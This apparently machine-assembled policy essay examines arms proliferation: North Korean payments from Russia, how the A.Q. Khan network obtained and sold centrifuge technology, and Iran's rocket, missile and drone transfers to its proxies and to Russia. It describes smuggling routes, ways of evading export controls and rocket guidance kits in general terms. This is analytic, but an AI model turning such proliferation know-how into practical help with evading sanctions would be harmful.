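Oil is the best-documented repayment. The Open Source Centre and the BBC used satellite images to count 43 visits by North Korean tankers to a Russian terminal between March and October 2024. They estimated that the ships carried more than a million barrels, although UN sanctions allow North Korea to import only 500,000 barrels of refined oil a year. Even at $100 a barrel, a million barrels would be worth only $100 million.

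North Korea also earns income from its workers abroad. MSMT's *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026) estimates that Russia hosted 15,000 to 30,000 of them at the end of 2025, each earning about $7,500 a year. Their combined wages would be roughly $110 million to $225 million a year, and the North Korean state takes most of that money. Some of the workers assemble military drones at Alabuga in Tatarstan. This may teach them skills that North Korea can use at home, and Russian training in drone operations may have done the same for its soldiers.

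Public evidence that Russia sent military equipment to North Korea consists largely of claims by unnamed governments within MSMT. One of them reports that Russia delivered at least one Pantsir, a vehicle that carries short-range air-defence weapons. MSMT also lists jamming equipment and data on how North Korean missiles performed, and it credits the data with improving the missiles' guidance. Ukrainian officials noticed the missiles becoming more accurate, but that alone does not show whether Russian data or North Korean engineering was responsible.

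The evidence of Russian help is weakest for North Korea's most sensitive programmes. *Evaluating Russian support for North Korea's nuclear weapons* (Crawford, Saiz Erausquin and Pawlus, 2026) examines how Russian assistance with missiles, satellites and finance might be advancing the nuclear programme. Vladimir Putin offered help with satellites when Kim Jong Un visited a Russian spaceport in September 2023, but the only satellite that North Korea launched in 2024 exploded soon after take-off.

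The oil and wages total a few hundred million dollars a year, while estimates of the value of what North Korea supplied run to billions. Russia may have paid the difference in cash, and MSMT says North Korean banks opened rouble accounts at a bank in South Ossetia, a Russian-backed breakaway region of Georgia. Russia may instead have provided technology, or still owe part of the bill. The estimates may also be too high. Park reports that North Korea's economy grew by 3.7 per cent in 2024, which the South Korean institute considered low for a country with such large arms exports.

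### What North Korea does not sell

There is no public sign that North Korea has ever sold a nuclear warhead or a complete intercontinental missile, so revenue may not be its only concern. Every expert whom Salisbury and Dolzikova interviewed thought it highly unlikely that North Korea would transfer a complete warhead. The two researchers suggest that it would worry about an enemy capturing an advanced system and learning how to defeat it. Some of their interviewees, however, thought that North Korea would sell any of its missiles at the right price.

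The sales to Russia partly support what those interviewees said. The KN-23, which Russia has fired at Ukraine, is a modern solid-fuelled missile that North Korea first displayed in 2019. Foreign investigators have taken the wreckage apart and identified its imported electronics. North Korea accepted that exposure even though it would rely on this short-range missile in a war with South Korea. It may have judged that money, battlefield testing and a powerful ally were worth the risk.

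North Korea has also reportedly passed up business for political reasons. Iraq negotiated for North Korean missile technology from 1999 to 2002 but received none. American investigators later reported that Iraq had paid $10 million in advance, which North Korea kept, saying that American scrutiny made delivery impossible. In November 2026 Ukrainian military intelligence said that North Korea had suspended deliveries of shells and KN-23 missiles to Russia because a Russian official had offered to help ease tensions between the two Koreas. If this is true, North Korea put its dispute with the South ahead of sales to its best customer. Reuters could not verify the claim (*Ukraine says North Korea temporarily halted missile shipments to ally Russia*, 2026), and Ukraine has an interest in dividing its enemies.

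This evidence does not overturn Kroenig's finding, which he hardly tested on North Korea, the state most likely to contradict it. His fourteen pairs do not include North Korea as a supplier, his definition leaves out reactors, and his data end in 2000. The Syrian reactor and the lithium advertisement suggest that money can motivate nuclear exports. But North Korea also met most of Kroenig's strategic conditions when it helped Syria. It could not have invaded Syria, both countries regarded the United States as an enemy, and no superpower could restrain North Korea. The case therefore cannot show whether money or strategy motivated North Korea. IGERT's version of the finding is that states sell nuclear help for gain when doing so does not endanger them. The case fits that version better than the claim that money hardly matters.

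## The A.Q. Khan network and who authorised it

Pakistan's nuclear exports are the closest known precedent for passing on stolen technology. Pakistan's government says A.Q. Khan acted alone when he sold centrifuges abroad. If that is true, Pakistan lost control of the technology rather than deciding to share it.

The most detailed public account is *A.Q. Khan and onward proliferation from Pakistan* (2009), an online copy of a chapter from a dossier that the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS) published in May 2007.

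### The theft from URENCO

Khan was a metallurgist who had studied in West Berlin, Delft and Leuven. In May 1972 he joined FDO, a Dutch engineering firm. FDO worked for the Dutch partner in URENCO, a British, Dutch and West German consortium that enriched uranium in gas centrifuges. These centrifuges can produce either fuel for power stations or material for bombs.

*A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (Laufer, 2005) describes how easily Khan got access to centrifuge designs. Within a week of starting work, he visited URENCO's plant at Almelo without official clearance but with his employers' consent. In September 1974, four months after India's first nuclear test, he wrote to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, to offer his services. Late that year, URENCO's Dutch partner asked him to translate German designs for more advanced centrifuges, and he had unsupervised access to them for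 16 days.

Dutch intelligence was already watching Khan because he kept asking about things outside his job. FDO moved him off enrichment work in October 1975, and in December he left suddenly for Pakistan. He took copied blueprints and contact details for nearly 100 companies that supplied centrifuge parts and materials. *Dr. Khan's Nuclear WalMart* (Clary, 2004) suggests that the list of suppliers may have mattered more than the designs. Khan later boasted that Pakistan could not even make sewing needles when its programme began.

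American intelligence officials twice persuaded the Dutch not to arrest Khan so they could keep watching him. In 1983, a Dutch court convicted him in absentia of espionage and sentenced him to four years in prison. He won an appeal in 1985 because he had never received a proper summons.

### From buying to selling

In July 1976 Bhutto gave Khan a laboratory of his own, later called Khan Research Laboratories (KRL). Khan had quarrelled with the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission (PAEC), which continued its own weapons work in competition with him. KRL first enriched uranium in April 1978, and by the mid-1980s Pakistan had enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon.

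Western governments restricted the sale of enrichment equipment, so Khan bought it in pieces. A Carnegie Endowment (2006) book review compares export controls to a filter that small parts could pass through but a complete centrifuge could not. Fitzpatrick (2007), in *Understanding Clandestine Nuclear Procurement Networks*, reports that Pakistan's buyers also forged order forms, sent material home in diplomatic bags and paid up to 50 per cent above the market price. Many sellers were willing to help. Mian (2007), in *A review of Nuclear Black Markets*, cites a claim by the Dutch businessman Henk Slebos, a lifelong friend of Khan, that he had worked with perhaps 1,000 European companies.

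In the mid-1980s KRL began switching to a newer centrifuge model, also based on a URENCO design. This left Khan with surplus machines and parts of the older model. He also ordered more components than Pakistan needed, reportedly twice as many, and apparently nobody in the government noticed. His foreign suppliers could earn far more by exporting to new customers than by supplying Pakistan, and many joined him. According to Laufer, Western intelligence services completely missed the shift to exports because they thought Khan was working only for Pakistan.

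### Iran, and an offer to Iraq

Iran first asked the Pakistani government for help in the mid-1980s. General Zia ul-Haq, then Pakistan's ruler, told his nuclear managers to "play around" with the Iranians but give them nothing substantial, according to his aides. In 1987 the two countries' atomic energy commissions agreed to cooperate on peaceful nuclear work, and Pakistan offered to train at least six Iranians.

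Khan's network offered Iran what Zia had refused. At a meeting in Dubai in 1987, its agents gave Iranian officials a handwritten one-page list of items for sale, with prices that reportedly ranged from millions to hundreds of millions of dollars. The items included a sample centrifuge, drawings for a complete plant and materials for 2,000 centrifuges. The Iranians reportedly agreed to pay $3 million for some of them and used the network's list of suppliers to look for the rest. The network also gave Iran a 15-page document that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) later linked to making weapon components. The CIA had learned of the sale by 1989, but according to Treverton and Arms's *The father of Iran's nuclear programme*, CIA analysts thought it was a one-off or had led nowhere.

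Iran and the Khan network struck a second deal in 1993. Iran received parts for 500 older centrifuges and drawings of the newer model, with deliveries starting in early 1994. It initially paid $3 million, but the total is not publicly known. B.S.A. Tahir, Khan's chief agent in Dubai, later told the IAEA that Iran also received three complete centrifuges of the newer model in 1997, which Iran denied.

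Pakistan had already used these centrifuges, and some broke when Iranians tried to assemble them. Iranian scientists blamed the poor parts for their slow progress. But the drawings and samples let them skip many research steps and learn to make centrifuges themselves. In early 2007 Iran had about 370 centrifuges running intermittently. The IISS dossier estimated that it was at least two or three years from having enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb. Iran later installed thousands more centrifuges, and in 2021 it began enriching uranium to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade.

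In 1990 an intermediary for Khan offered enrichment technology and a bomb design to Iraq, which had just fought an eight-year war with Iran. He wanted $5 million in advance and a 10 per cent commission on all purchases. The head of Iraq's nuclear agency wanted to explore the offer but warned that it might be a Western trap, and the 1991 Gulf War ended the matter. UN inspectors found an Iraqi memo about the offer in 1995, among thousands of documents at a chicken farm. IAEA officials were convinced that the offer was genuine, although everyone involved was dead or unwilling to talk.

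### North Korea's missiles and Pakistan's centrifuges

Pakistan's dealings with North Korea began as an official arms trade. American sanctions in 1990 stopped the delivery of F-16 aircraft that Pakistan had already bought, while India was developing ballistic missiles. Pakistani officials went to see a prototype of the Nodong in 1992. Benazir Bhutto, Zulfikar's daughter and then prime minister, secured a missile agreement in Pyongyang in December 1993. The two governments apparently agreed on 12 to 25 missiles in November 1995. KRL, which also worked on missiles, tested its own version of the Nodong, the Ghauri, in April 1998.

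In the late 1990s Khan sent North Korea centrifuges, drawings and a small amount of uranium gas, and North Korean experts received secret briefings at KRL. Western governments estimated that he sent about 20 centrifuges. Pervez Musharraf, who became army chief in 1998 and took power in a coup a year later, gave the number as "probably a dozen" in 2005 and nearly two dozen in his 2006 memoir.

Many analysts believe Pakistan gave North Korea centrifuges in partial exchange for the missiles. In 1996 Pakistan's foreign reserves would have covered only three weeks of imports, and a North Korean defector said the two countries had agreed a nuclear barter that summer. Pakistan says it paid $210 million in cash for the whole missile package. This is possible, since Pakistan imported $819 million worth of arms in 1995–96, and the price is in line with what North Korea charged for other missiles.

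The lack of a money trail makes a barter more likely than a private sale by Khan, though it does not show who agreed to the barter. If Khan had sold the centrifuges privately, North Korea should have paid him or his associates. Pakistan would have had good reason to publicise such payments, but it has never produced evidence of any.

Clary objects that Pakistan had already acquired better missiles from China by 1997, so it had little reason to give up so much for Nodongs. But KRL's rivals, including PAEC, were responsible for the Chinese missiles. Khan needed the Nodong to stay important, and it let him test a missile a year before PAEC was ready. A barter could therefore have made sense for Khan's laboratory even if it made little sense for Pakistan.

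North Korea's first nuclear test, in 2006, used plutonium from its own reactor and did not depend on Khan's help. His centrifuges were useful to North Korea mainly as models to copy. In April 2003 French, German and Egyptian authorities stopped a shipment of 22 tonnes of tubes suitable for centrifuges on its way to North Korea. In November 2010 North Korea showed visiting American scientists an enrichment plant that its engineers said held 2,000 centrifuges.

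### Libya

Libya had been trying to get a nuclear bomb since the 1970s. It reportedly gave Zulfikar Bhutto between $100 million and $500 million, hoping for weapons technology in return, but Pakistan's government offered only training.

Libyan intelligence approached Khan in 1997 and met him and Tahir in Istanbul. The network soon began sending 20 complete centrifuges of the older model and most of the parts for another 200. In 2000 it sent two of the newer model as samples, and Libya ordered 10,000 more. Each centrifuge had about 100 parts, so the order called for roughly a million parts, far more than Khan could take from Pakistan's surplus. The network arranged for companies in Malaysia, Turkey and South Africa to make parts, and planned to produce some of the most difficult ones in a workshop in Libya.

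The network also delivered the uranium gas that American tests traced to North Korea, although the IAEA's less extensive tests of one container did not find the same traces. Libya received the Chinese warhead drawings in late 2001 or early 2002 and later handed them to inspectors in a bag from an Islamabad dry cleaner. Some of the drawings were missing.

Libya paid the network at least $100 million, according to American officials. It never enriched uranium with what it bought, and inspectors found many of the parts in unopened boxes. Libya had few trained engineers and little of the tacit knowledge that an enrichment plant requires. The IISS dossier estimated that Libya was at least three or four years from a weapon, even with more help from the network.

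### The BBC China and Khan's confession

In March 2003 Libya opened secret talks with Britain, and later the United States, about giving up its weapons programmes, but it was reluctant to admit how much it had. That October American, British, German and Italian authorities diverted the *BBC China*, a German freighter bound for Libya, to the Italian port of Taranto and removed Malaysian-made parts for 1,000 centrifuges. The seizure showed Libya that other governments had discovered its supply line. In December it publicly renounced its nuclear programme and began to disclose its purchases. The Italian authorities had overlooked a container of parts from Turkey, which the Libyans reported when it arrived in March 2004.

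American officials had meanwhile shown Musharraf their evidence against Khan. On 4 February 2004 Khan confessed on Pakistani television, in English, and said that the government had never authorised the transfers. Musharraf pardoned him the next day. Khan stayed under house arrest until 2009 and later retracted his confession. Pakistan passed Khan written questions from foreign governments but did not let their investigators interview him.

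Investigators who compared Libya's records with the accounts of network members found that important components had disappeared in 2003, along with several complete centrifuges that the network kept in Dubai for demonstrations. The equipment never turned up. The middlemen said they had destroyed it, but the IISS dossier says they more likely hid or sold it, possibly to an unknown fourth customer.

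In 2007, Syria was the leading suspect for the network's fourth customer, but nobody had substantiated the allegations. Joshua Pollack has argued that the customer was India, Pakistan's main enemy. If Khan knowingly sold to India, the sale could hardly have been Pakistani policy. However, Fitzpatrick notes that some South African firms and individuals supplied both India and Pakistan, so a middleman could have passed the technology to India without telling Khan.

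### The case for state policy

Khan's exports lasted more than fifteen years and were hard to overlook. He made at least 13 trips to North Korea with military personnel from KRL. Aircraft owned by Pakistan's air force or companies connected with it probably carried some of the centrifuges. Khan reportedly told investigators that three successive army chiefs, including Musharraf, knew of his dealings with North Korea. Current and former officers strongly deny this.

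The strongest evidence of high-level support concerns Iran. General Mirza Aslam Beg, the army chief from 1988 to 1991, wanted an alliance with Iran and Afghanistan in "strategic defiance" of the United States. Two American officials said that Beg threatened to give Iran nuclear technology if Washington stopped selling arms to Pakistan. Several sources report that Pakistani and Iranian leaders agreed in 1991 to exchange nuclear technology for oil. According to Robert Oakley, then the American ambassador, Pakistan's president and prime minister told Iran that they would not carry out the agreement. Beg denies authorising any transfer.

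*Closure of the Pakistan-Based A. Q. Khan Network Case* (Mishra, 2006), a paper for an Indian defence institute, argues that Pakistan closed its investigation too early and left the complicity of its state agencies hidden. The short investigation suggests that officials had something to hide, but they may have been hiding negligence or the secrets of Pakistan's own programme.

No single policy explains all the sales. The first deal with Iran came under Zia, who distrusted Iran's government, and the second came after Beg had retired. A government seeking an alliance with Iran would not have offered Iraq a bomb design. Libya's payments were also small for the risk Pakistan's government would have been taking. By comparison, Saudi Arabia reportedly paid China $3 billion for a few dozen DF-3 missiles.

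### The case for a rogue official

In 2004 Clary concluded that neither state policy nor a rogue official coherently explained the evidence. But in his 2005 master's thesis for the US Naval Postgraduate School, *The A. Q. Khan network causes and implications*, he argued that Khan was "largely a rogue actor outside of state oversight". According to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, Clary found no proof that the state knew of the transfers and thought it had too much to lose and too little to gain from them. The clearest beneficiaries were Khan and his associates, who had bank accounts in Pakistan, Dubai and Switzerland.

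Feroz Khan, a retired Pakistani brigadier who is not related to A.Q. Khan, reached a similar conclusion in his 2012 book *Eating Grass*. He had worked in the military division that took charge of the nuclear programme, and he interviewed many of its former leaders. According to *South Asia's Distinctive Arms Race*, Michael Krepon's review in Arms Control Today, Feroz Khan accepts that the state approved the buying network but argues that A.Q. Khan built the selling network without permission, out of greed and hubris. Feroz Khan writes that the authorities were shocked to discover how much A.Q. Khan had sold.

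Feroz Khan helped advise Clary's thesis, so the two accounts are not fully independent. Both also depend on what Pakistani officials chose to reveal. Krepon, who worked closely with Feroz Khan for years, calls the book semi-official and doubts that all the sales were unauthorised, especially those to Iran under Beg. In a later paper, Clary wrote of Pakistan's "inability or unwillingness" to control the network, which allows for more official complicity than his thesis did.

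Mian suggests that Pakistan's leaders may have decided not to ask about Khan's activities so that they could deny knowledge if Washington confronted them. This would explain why investigators have found no written order. It would also mean that the leaders tolerated a risk they could have reduced.

### A different answer for each customer

Fitzpatrick, who edited the IISS dossier, holds that Khan was both a government representative and an independent businessman, "in varying degrees according to the circumstances". The dossier treats officials who knew of a sale and let it continue as complicit, but not necessarily as having authorised it.

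On this view, the Libya deal was almost entirely private, because the network made most of the parts outside Pakistan and most deliveries came after Khan had lost his post at KRL. The offer to Iraq also looks private. North Korea is the most likely case of official complicity, because the centrifuges were supplied alongside an authorised missile trade. Iran falls in between. Beg and some of Benazir Bhutto's advisers reportedly encouraged the contacts, but no evidence has emerged that anyone gave Khan a clear order.

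Hassan Abbas, a former Pakistani police officer who helped investigate Khan, also divides the sales by period. According to Open Magazine's *The Paradoxical State*, a review of his book, Abbas believes Beg and like-minded officers supported the first transfers to Iran, while those of the mid-1990s were Khan's own doing. By then Pakistan and Iran backed opposing sides in Afghanistan. He thinks the state arranged a barter with North Korea in 1994 but Khan acted alone there later in the decade. However, most accounts place the first centrifuge shipments to North Korea in about 1997, when Abbas thinks Khan was acting alone.

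A mixed explanation fits the evidence best, although it is the hardest to disprove. It weakens Kroenig's use of the case, because he treats Iran, North Korea and Libya alike as recipients of Pakistani state help. If Khan sold to Libya privately, Pakistan's strategic interests cannot explain that sale. Khan's own motives were mixed too. He reportedly told interrogators that more nuclear states would draw Western attention away from Pakistan, so he may have believed he was helping his country while enriching himself.

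### How secret buying made selling possible

Pakistan could not buy enrichment equipment openly, so it freed Khan from the usual controls. For years only the president had the authority to question what he imported or exported. From 1976 nobody checked his foreign travel, and his itinerary was a state secret. His organisation had customs privileges that no other in Pakistan had, and he used front companies abroad to hide where cargo was going. He needed all of this to smuggle parts into Pakistan, and he could use it equally well to send them out.

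The people best placed to stop Khan had little reason to do so. KRL's security staff reported to him, and their task was to keep foreign spies out. Clary explains that the army often gave these posts to officers near retirement, who hoped Khan would employ them afterwards. Several state agencies screened ordinary employees, but each organisation vetted its own senior staff, so Khan in effect vetted himself. Pakistani officials assumed that Western governments complained about him to sabotage the nuclear programme, and they attributed PAEC's warnings to rivalry.

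The Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission (PAEC) also bought equipment abroad in secret, but unlike Khan's laboratory, it had to answer to government auditors. No comparable private export business is known to have operated at PAEC. A comparison of two laboratories cannot prove that audits explain the difference, especially as Khan was unusually ambitious, but it supports Clary's broader argument that states struggle to balance safety against speed and flexibility.

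Divided government made the problem worse. Between Zia's death in 1988 and Musharraf's coup in 1999, the president, the prime minister and the army chief competed for power. An official in Khan's position could treat encouragement from one of them, or from an adviser, as permission from the state. The others might not know about it, or might not want to confront a national hero.

Musharraf's government eventually required Khan to get approval for foreign trips. It removed him from KRL in March 2001, after he refused to explain a planned flight with stops in Iran. By then the network no longer needed the laboratory. Khan moved his operations to Dubai, where Tahir ran the business and the network reportedly copied the bomb design onto computer disks. Shipments to Libya continued for more than two years after Khan's removal.

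## Iran's missiles and drones for Hezbollah, the Houthis and Russia

It is much clearer who authorised Iran's arms transfers than who authorised A.Q. Khan's sales. The Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a military force that answers to Iran's supreme leader, runs the transfers, mostly through its foreign branch, the Quds Force. It is uncertain how much say Iran keeps over the weapons after delivery, because Hezbollah and the Houthis, the movement that rules most of northern Yemen, have their own aims, and Russia is far stronger than Iran.

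### Why states arm proxies

A government in a dispute can attack with its own forces or help a rebel group to fight. Salehyan (2010), in *The Delegation of War to Rebel Organizations*, describes the second choice as a principal-agent relationship, in which the government is the principal and the rebels act as its agent. The government loses none of its own soldiers. Rebels know the terrain and can govern the territory they capture, and local people often accept them more readily than foreign troops. Other governments also tend to condemn covert support less strongly than an invasion, because they cannot easily tell how far the supporting government directs the fighting.

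Salehyan reports that 134 of 285 rebel groups active since 1945 had an explicit or widely accepted foreign patron, and another 30 allegedly had one. Researchers who count only clashes between national armies miss much of this support. For example, the standard dataset Salehyan examined recorded no military dispute between Iran and Israel, although Iran had been arming Hezbollah for years.

Despite these savings, an agent may not do what its patron wants. A patron knows less about a group than the group's leaders do, so it may choose an incompetent or unreliable one. Once armed, the group can keep the money, start fights the patron wants to avoid, or turn against the patron. Rwanda armed Laurent Kabila's rebels, who overthrew the government of Zaire in 1997. Kabila then expelled his Rwandan advisers and armed Rwanda's enemies.

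Patrons can limit these risks by choosing groups that share their religion or language, sending advisers to watch them, and threatening to cut off supplies. That threat is weaker when the group needs the supplies less. Salehyan suggests that this is why some patrons give rebels enough to keep fighting but not enough to win.

Political scientists usually apply this theory to lawful bodies, such as government agencies, to make them work better. *Agents of Destruction?* (Byman and Kreps, 2010) applies it to terrorist groups and their state sponsors, whose relationship outsiders want to disrupt. One weakness in that relationship is that the sponsor's control conflicts with secrecy. *Indirect Governance at War* (Heinkelmann-Wild and Mehrl, 2021) distinguishes hands-on support, which lets a sponsor direct the rebels, from hands-off support, which lets it plausibly deny involvement. A sponsor that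 posts officers with a rebel unit learns more about the unit, but an enemy can capture them.

### Rockets and guidance kits for Hezbollah

Iran's Revolutionary Guards founded Hezbollah in 1982. For years Iran sent the group mostly simple, unguided rockets by air to Damascus, overland through Iraq and Syria, or by sea. Syria also supplied weapons of its own. By the start of the 2006 war with Israel, Hezbollah had about 15,000 rockets and missiles, according to USIP's *Hezbollah’s Iranian Arms*.

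That war shows that a proxy can use weapons in ways its supplier did not plan. In July 2006 Hezbollah captured two Israeli soldiers in a cross-border raid, and Israel responded with a 34-day war in which Hezbollah fired about 4,000 rockets. Hezbollah's leader, Hassan Nasrallah, said afterwards that he would not have ordered the raid if he had known it would lead to such a war. Many analysts think Iran had supplied the rockets mainly to deter an attack on itself, but Hezbollah used up a large part of them in a war that neither had intended.

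Iran later began to improve the rockets already in Lebanon. An unguided rocket cannot correct its course, so a small error at launch can make it miss by a kilometre or more at long range. A conversion kit adds a satellite-navigation receiver, a small computer and movable fins. The computer compares the rocket's position with its planned path and turns the fins to steer it back. USIP says that Iran has reportedly supplied such kits since 2016, for rockets that include the Zelzal-2, and that each kit is the size of a suitcase. The kits are therefore much easier to smuggle than a Zelzal-2, which is more than eight metres long.

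Local conversion became more important when Hezbollah lost its supply route. In the autumn of 2024 Israel killed Nasrallah and destroyed much of the group's arsenal. A ceasefire began on 27 November, and less than two weeks later Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria fell, which largely closed the land route from Iran. Deccan Herald cites security experts and Lebanese officials who say Hezbollah then relied more on making weapons locally from guidance kits and other components. The defence publisher Janes believes Hezbollah can make rocket bodies, fins, nose cones, warheads and smaller motors.

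Factories can be easier to attack than convoys because they stay in one place. Israel attacked the area around Janta, in eastern Lebanon, four times in the ten months after the ceasefire. *Hezbollah*, by the Israeli research centre Alma, says one target in September 2025 was a site for making precision missiles. Large missiles are also hard to hide. Hezbollah's Iranian Fateh-110s and Syrian Scuds need maintenance and temperature-controlled storage, according to an expert quoted in RUSI's *Hezbollah’s barrage of missiles catches Israel off-guard* (2026).

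According to Hidabroot's *How Iran Turned Hezbollah Into a Self-Sufficient Missile Force*, an Israeli summary of a Reuters investigation, Iran also sent Revolutionary Guards officers into Lebanon after the ceasefire, and they restored Hezbollah's command structure and helped it develop local production. The aim was for Hezbollah to be able to keep firing even if Israel cut off its supplies.

Iran's investment in Hezbollah has had uneven results. Hezbollah's arsenal did not deter Israel from attacking Iran in June 2025, and the group stayed out of that twelve-day war. On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on the first day. Hezbollah then attacked Israel, although few observers had expected it to risk another war, according to *What military capabilities does Hezbollah still have?* (Jadah, 2026). Middle East Eye concludes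 from Hezbollah's performance that the group had spent the 15-month ceasefire preparing for this war.

Hezbollah lost thousands of fighters after joining the war, while Israel lost a few dozen soldiers, according to Washington Examiner's *Beleaguered Hezbollah using respite from ceasefire to rearm and reconstitute*. In June, a firmer ceasefire replaced the weak one from April as part of an agreement between the United States and Iran. Israeli troops still occupied villages in southern Lebanon in October.

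By then Iran was mostly sending money. Bassam and Gebeily (2026) report in *Hezbollah readies for new regional war with funds from Iran, sources say* that Hezbollah had received tens of millions of dollars for its forces and about $200 million to help displaced families. Hezbollah was buying explosives and making drones to fly into Israeli positions. Israeli defence officials also reported more attempts by the Quds Force to move weapons through Syria, according to Israel National News' *Supposed ceasefire* (2026). If they are right, the route is harder to use than before but not closed.

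These losses have probably increased Iran's influence over Hezbollah, which has fewer leaders of its own, needs outside money to rebuild and has worked with Iranian officers inside its command. In 2006, by contrast, it had a large stockpile and could start a war without asking anyone.

### Smuggled parts for the Houthis

The Houthis had an army before they had much Iranian help. They fought six wars against Yemen's government between 2004 and 2010. In December 2009 they fired several artillery rockets at Saudi Arabia, in what may have been their first cross-border attack on the country (Gornall, 2026, *How much firepower do Yemen’s Houthis still possess?*). They seized Yemen's capital, Sanaa, in September 2014. Their first ballistic missiles came from the Yemeni army's stocks. *How Seized Stockpiles, Iran and Chinese Parts Built the Houthis’ Missile* (Abdelrahman, 2026) describes an arsenal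 that combines these captured weapons with Iranian assistance and Chinese components.

Iran has no land route to Yemen, and a UN arms embargo has covered the Houthis since 2015. Smugglers therefore bring weapons in small wooden ships, often through Somalia, or overland from Oman, or hidden in containers of ordinary cargo. In July 2025 Yemeni forces opposed to the Houthis intercepted more than 750 tonnes of weapons and parts, the largest such seizure they had made.

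The UN's panel of experts on Yemen has done the most detailed public work on where the Houthis' weapons come from. It examined the wreckage of missiles that the Houthis fired at Saudi Arabia in 2017. The missiles had the dimensions and internal layout of the Qiam-1, an Iranian relative of the Scud with no tail fins. Rough welding suggested that smugglers had brought them into Yemen in sections for the Houthis to weld together. The panel also found that one Houthi drone, the Qasef-1, was virtually identical to an Iranian model. In January 2018 it concluded that Iran had broken the arms embargo by failing to prevent the supply, but it did not identify who had sent the missiles.

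Forensic work can also suggest that a proxy did not carry out an attack it claimed. In September 2019, drones and cruise missiles hit Saudi Arabia's oil plant at Abqaiq, and the Houthis said they had launched them. The UN panel judged this unlikely because the weapons lacked the range to come from Yemen and had approached from the north. The Houthis' claim gave some cover to whoever did launch the weapons, which a proxy can do without taking part in an attack.

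The shipments now consist mainly of materials for making weapons. Such materials made up more than 80 per cent of the goods that authorities seized on the way to the Houthis in 2024 and 2025, according to a database that EconoTimes' *Arms Seizure Data Point to Houthi Shift Toward Local Weapons Assembly* (2026) attributes to the Century Foundation, an American research institute. Seizures are an imperfect guide to the whole trade. Customs officers who search containers mostly miss weapons too large to ship that way, which may inflate the share of materials. But small parts are also easier to miss than missiles, so the true share could be higher.

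Responsible Statecraft notes that the Houthis need skilled workers as well as components to assemble working anti-ship and air-defence weapons. The UN panel reported in 2024 that Iranian, Hezbollah and Iraqi specialists had trained the Houthis, who still could not develop or produce complex weapons without foreign help. Two years later, Conflict Armament Research found that Iranian support and foreign-made components were still sustaining the missile and drone programmes, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Houthis expand Red Sea threat with Iranian weapons, foreign tech*. However, many of those components are commercial goods, and the Houthis have spent several years finding suppliers and income outside Iran.

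### Shahed drones for Russia

Russia is a customer rather than a proxy, and Iran never had a realistic chance of directing Russia's war in Ukraine. Iran began delivering finished Shahed-136 attack drones in the summer of 2022, by aircraft and by ship across the Caspian Sea. The Shahed is a slow, propeller-driven aircraft that flies to a set of coordinates and explodes on impact. Russia first used it in Ukraine that September, under the name Geran-2. Iran denied the sale, then said in November that it had supplied a small number of drones before the invasion.

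Within months the two countries agreed to build a production line in the Alabuga industrial zone in Tatarstan, more than 1,000 kilometres from Ukraine. Leaked documents put the contract at $1.75 billion for 6,000 drones, along with the equipment, software and training to make them. This comes to about $290,000 a drone. The plan transferred the work in stages:

- Workers at Alabuga would first assemble complete kits from Iran.
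- They would then make the airframes themselves and fit Iranian engines and electronics.
- By September 2025 they would be making drones with little Iranian help.

The plant built drones faster than planned. Ukrainian military intelligence estimated that the plant made 2,738 in 2023 and 5,760 in the first nine months of 2024, so it had built 6,000 over a year ahead of schedule. In 2025 the Ukrainian estimate was about 2,700 attack drones a month. Ukraine has little reason to understate the threat, so these estimates may be too high, but the number of drones Russia launches each month makes output on this scale credible.

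Vivdych (2026), in *Russia’s secret drone math*, describes more recent leaked papers from Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, about a carbon-fibre plant in Tatarstan that could supply 28,000 more drone bodies a year and raise output by 78 per cent by 2029. Those figures imply that Russia already makes about 36,000 a year. In September 2026 satellite images showed five new production halls at Alabuga, according to Zoria (2026), in *Russia built five more halls for the drones it assembles*. NV's *Russia moves some Shahed production underground at Alabuga* (2026) adds that Russia is building about 42,000 square metres of underground workshops to protect the production line from Ukrainian attacks.

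Russia did almost none of the drone production at first, but by mid-2025 about 90 per cent of the stages took place at Alabuga or other Russian sites, according to a Western intelligence estimate. The estimate counts manufacturing stages rather than parts, many of which Russia still imports. Ukrainian investigators regularly find Western-designed chips in drone wreckage. Zoria reports that the Alabuga plant also uses Chinese components, so Russia has replaced its dependence on Iran partly with dependence on China.

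Russia's cost per drone fell as production grew. Ukrainian intelligence estimated it at about $200,000 in 2022 and about $70,000 in 2025. Iran gave up later sales to Russia by selling it the production line, much as North Korea had done with its Scud factories.

Iran received money from Russia, including one payment of about two tonnes of gold, according to leaked emails. It also received Yak-130 training aircraft in 2023. The Su-35 fighters it wanted most had not arrived when Israel attacked in June 2025, and Russia did not fight for Iran in that war.

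It is less clear whether Russia has shared its improvements to the drones with Iran. Russian engineers have added heavier warheads, antennas that resist jamming and, on some drones, cameras and radio links that let an operator steer. Iran could use all of these, since Israeli and American forces jam satellite navigation. But the public evidence that Russia has shared them is much weaker than the evidence of Iran's original sale. Russia also had a reason to be cautious in 2026, when Iran was firing at Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, because Moscow wants good relations with both countries.

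### What Iran kept back

Iran was slower to give Russia ballistic missiles than drones. The United States said in September 2024 that Iran had delivered the Fath-360, which has a range of about 120 kilometres, and Iran denied it. Officials later told Reuters that the shipment had not included launchers, and by mid-2025 no one had confirmed that Russia had fired any of the missiles. Iran has several longer-range missiles that would have been more useful to Russia. European governments had threatened new penalties if Iran sent missiles, and Iran needed its own stock for a war with Israel.

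Iran seems to have chosen weapons for its proxies based more on geography than on trust. Hezbollah is on Israel's border, so rockets and short-range missiles are enough. The Houthis are more than 1,600 kilometres from Israel and can reach it only with some of Iran's longest-range missiles, so Iran has given them its longest-range exports even though they are the proxy it controls least.

Iran has apparently not made the Houthis self-sufficient in the hardest parts of the work, such as guidance systems and large engines. The public record does not show whether Iran withheld this knowledge or whether Yemen lacks the industry to use it. There is no public evidence that Iran has supplied nuclear, chemical or biological weapons to Hezbollah, the Houthis or Russia.

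### Who decides when the Houthis fight

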